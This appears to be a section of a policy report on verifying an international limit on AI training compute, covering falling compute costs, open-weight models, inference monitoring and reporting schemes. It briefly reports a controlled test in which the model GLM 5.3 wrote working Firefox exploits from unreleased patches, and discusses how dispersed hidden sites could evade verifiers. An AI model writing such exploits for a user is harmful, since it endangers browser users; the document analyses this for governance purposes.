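Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the openly available model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The testers used an existing model, so a limit on new training runs would have made no difference.

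Such uses are also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to the Firefox attacks, they would cost about $77 each after one year and $6 after two. Benchmark prices are only a rough guide to the price of a cyberattack, but it seems clear that the price is falling.

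Barnett suggests that if making a model dangerous takes a lot of inference, only large sites that are already monitored could do it. This is reasonable for the most expensive uses, but not for an attack that costs $1,000. *Beyond Training* (2026) also warns that many small sites might together run as much inference as one large site without any of them being detectable. Inference is easier to spread across sites than training because separate inference jobs hardly need to communicate.

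The claim that new abilities come only from development is therefore false. But the most advanced abilities may still need a large training run first, with extra inference only building on it. In that case, a training limit would restrict how capable models are before extra inference, but it wouldn't control everything people do with them.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Drexler's section 40 helps explain why use is so much harder to control than training. He concludes that 10^15 operations per second, or 1 PFLOP/s, is probably enough for a machine to match the human brain's basic functions. A machine with that speed cost about $150,000 in 2017, and a single H100 is now about as fast.

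His method avoids comparing brain cells with transistors. He takes a task that machines already did about as well as people and calculates

ratio = share of the brain's activity the task would need / share of a 1 PFLOP/s machine the task needs

A ratio above 1 suggests that the machine has more capacity than the brain.

| Task | Share of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
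| Recognising ten images a second | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence a second | 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 |

The machine's shares come from published results, but the brain's shares are largely Drexler's judgement. If translation needed only 1/10,000 of the brain, its ratio would be 1. Drexler argues that to overturn his conclusion, the brain's share would have to be implausibly small for a wide range of tasks. Other methods give very different answers. He cites estimates based on simulating the brain, and the most detailed simulation implies that a 1 PFLOP/s machine has only a ten-millionth of the necessary capacity. The tasks machines did well in 2017 may also be the ones that suit them best.

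Even if the conclusion is right, it applies only to running finished software. Drexler assumes that "suitable software" already exists, and developing it can take vastly more computing than using it. He estimates that training takes about 10^19 operations for the image and speech systems and 10^21 for translation. A 1 PFLOP/s machine could do the first in about three hours and the second in about 12 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would take the same machine about 3,200 years.

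The developer has to train the system only once. Divided among a billion tasks, 10^26 operations come to 10^17 per task, or 100 seconds on the same machine. Drexler therefore argues that a system can take a lot of computation to train and still be used widely, because each use needs little. Barnett notes that a current model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

This gap is the best reason to monitor training and leave most use alone. It also means that missing one forbidden run could be very serious, because the verifier would then have to find a handful of GPUs instead of thousands.

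### What a fixed threshold would miss

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP because they could produce some dangerous ability. Suppose also that better methods and data cut the compute needed for that ability to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The ability would need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years (10^26 / 3²) and 1.2 × 10^24 after four (10^26 / 3⁴). A developer could then produce it legally with about 1% of the permitted compute.

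After two years, the threshold would still cover models that would originally have needed more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and after four years, those that would have needed more than 8.1 × 10^27. Models between the original limit and those levels would have become legal.

The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. It gives the compute needed for the original ability and the number of H100s, starting from 29,000, that could supply it in 100 days.

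| Yearly fall in compute needs | After two years (FLOP) | H100s | After four years (FLOP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 290 | 10^22 | 3 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^19 | Less than 1 |

The threefold rate is a common estimate but may be too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about the same figure from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks and gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold,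 though he says this guess could easily change.

At tenfold a year, a threshold that at first required a search for 29,000 chips would require a search for 290 after two years. But there are two reasons not to read the table too literally.

Some of the measured progress comes from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. This takes so little compute only because somebody has already trained the larger model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the required compute falls once someone has reached an ability, so its high figure isn't a good guide to progress toward new abilities. An agreement that stopped the largest training runs would also stop the supply of better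 models to copy.

Many improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that such improvements may help little at small scales, or even hurt. The smallest numbers in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for the verifier. But the experiments stopped far below the size of any treaty threshold, so the size of the error is unknown.

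Meanwhile, the largest runs may keep growing. If they began at 10^26 FLOP and grew fivefold a year, they would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If an ability first appeared in a run of that size, the computing power needed to reproduce it would take almost three more years to fall below the original threshold at the threefold rate, but only 17 months at the tenfold rate. A fixed threshold can therefore give governments some warning of a new ability even when it can't contain the ability for long.

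### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may spread an ability much sooner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

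Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither figure measures the lag behind the best existing models, because labs may have stronger ones they haven't released, as Raschka points out.

Open models matter for verification mainly because nobody can recall them. Barnett reports that the leading ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and argues that a government couldn't prove it had deleted every copy even if it had. Each copy can become the basis for many services with little or no further training. This strongly supports the argument that services would be hard to monitor.

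The three-month lag could change, though. Companies that release open models also train them on large numbers of chips, so an agreement that covered those companies would apply to their next models too. It would not affect models already released. The later the agreement, the more capable the models that would remain permanently available.

### Possible responses and their costs

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. At a threefold improvement per year, a treaty that began with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would need a limit of about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to cover models of the same ability. With a lower limit, inspectors would have to account for more chip time and find smaller hidden sites, and the treaty would forbid more harmless research. Barnett thinks monitoring compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

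Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite, raising the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure covers too many older models for regulators to examine. They want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But a treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach needs a lower threshold. One threshold probably can't serve both aims for long, so negotiators would have to choose between them before agreeing on a number.

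A verifier could also monitor inference. Barnett describes two methods. The verifier could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development, or check that chips run only approved models. Checking the model is less intrusive, because the verifier doesn't have to judge what each user is doing. But it wouldn't have stopped the Firefox attacks if GLM 5.3 had been on the approved list. Looking for forbidden work might have stopped them, but it would require examining what people ask their chatbots.

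Either way, the verifier would have to cover even small groups of chips, because a dangerous model might need only a few. The amount of work is also growing quickly. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate for two years, a verifier that checked the same number of jobs would cover only about a twentieth of the share it covered at the start. For the most scattered inference, *Beyond Training* falls back on controls built into the chips, but those are years from widespread use.

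Reporting by service would make more use of Drexler's model. Each provider could declare which general model its service used, how much extra training it had done, how much computing each job could use and which other services it could call. A verifier could then add up the compute behind a whole product. If 40 services had each used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each would be below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they would have used 2 × 10^26. The verifier would have to count a shared general model only once, or ordinary products would appear to break the limit.

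Such reports would mean a lot of paperwork for small companies, and the stated task might be the least useful part of them. A general model can translate a letter or attack a browser, so "translation" describes what the provider sells more than what the system can do. Limits on computing time and on connections to other services would be easier to check than the task. Frequent updates are also a problem, because Erben and colleagues found no clear way to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Companies could design their products around whatever definition regulators chose.

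Limits on research would slow the fall in how much computing power AI needs. Barnett expects governments to need some of these limits to restrain AI for more than a few months, and would prefer to restrict only work that increases general abilities. Even narrow limits would prevent some useful discoveries and reduce scientific freedom. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of a secret research programme too.

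Drexler's model also treats AI research as a set of services that machines increasingly perform. As machines do more of this research, interviews with human researchers will reveal less. There are already signs of this shift at OpenAI, where contributors to the programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could improve training methods rapidly through inference alone. The verifier would then have to distinguish AI research from all the other inference in a data centre, where a model improving a forbidden training method and a model repairing a company's website may both appear to be writing code.
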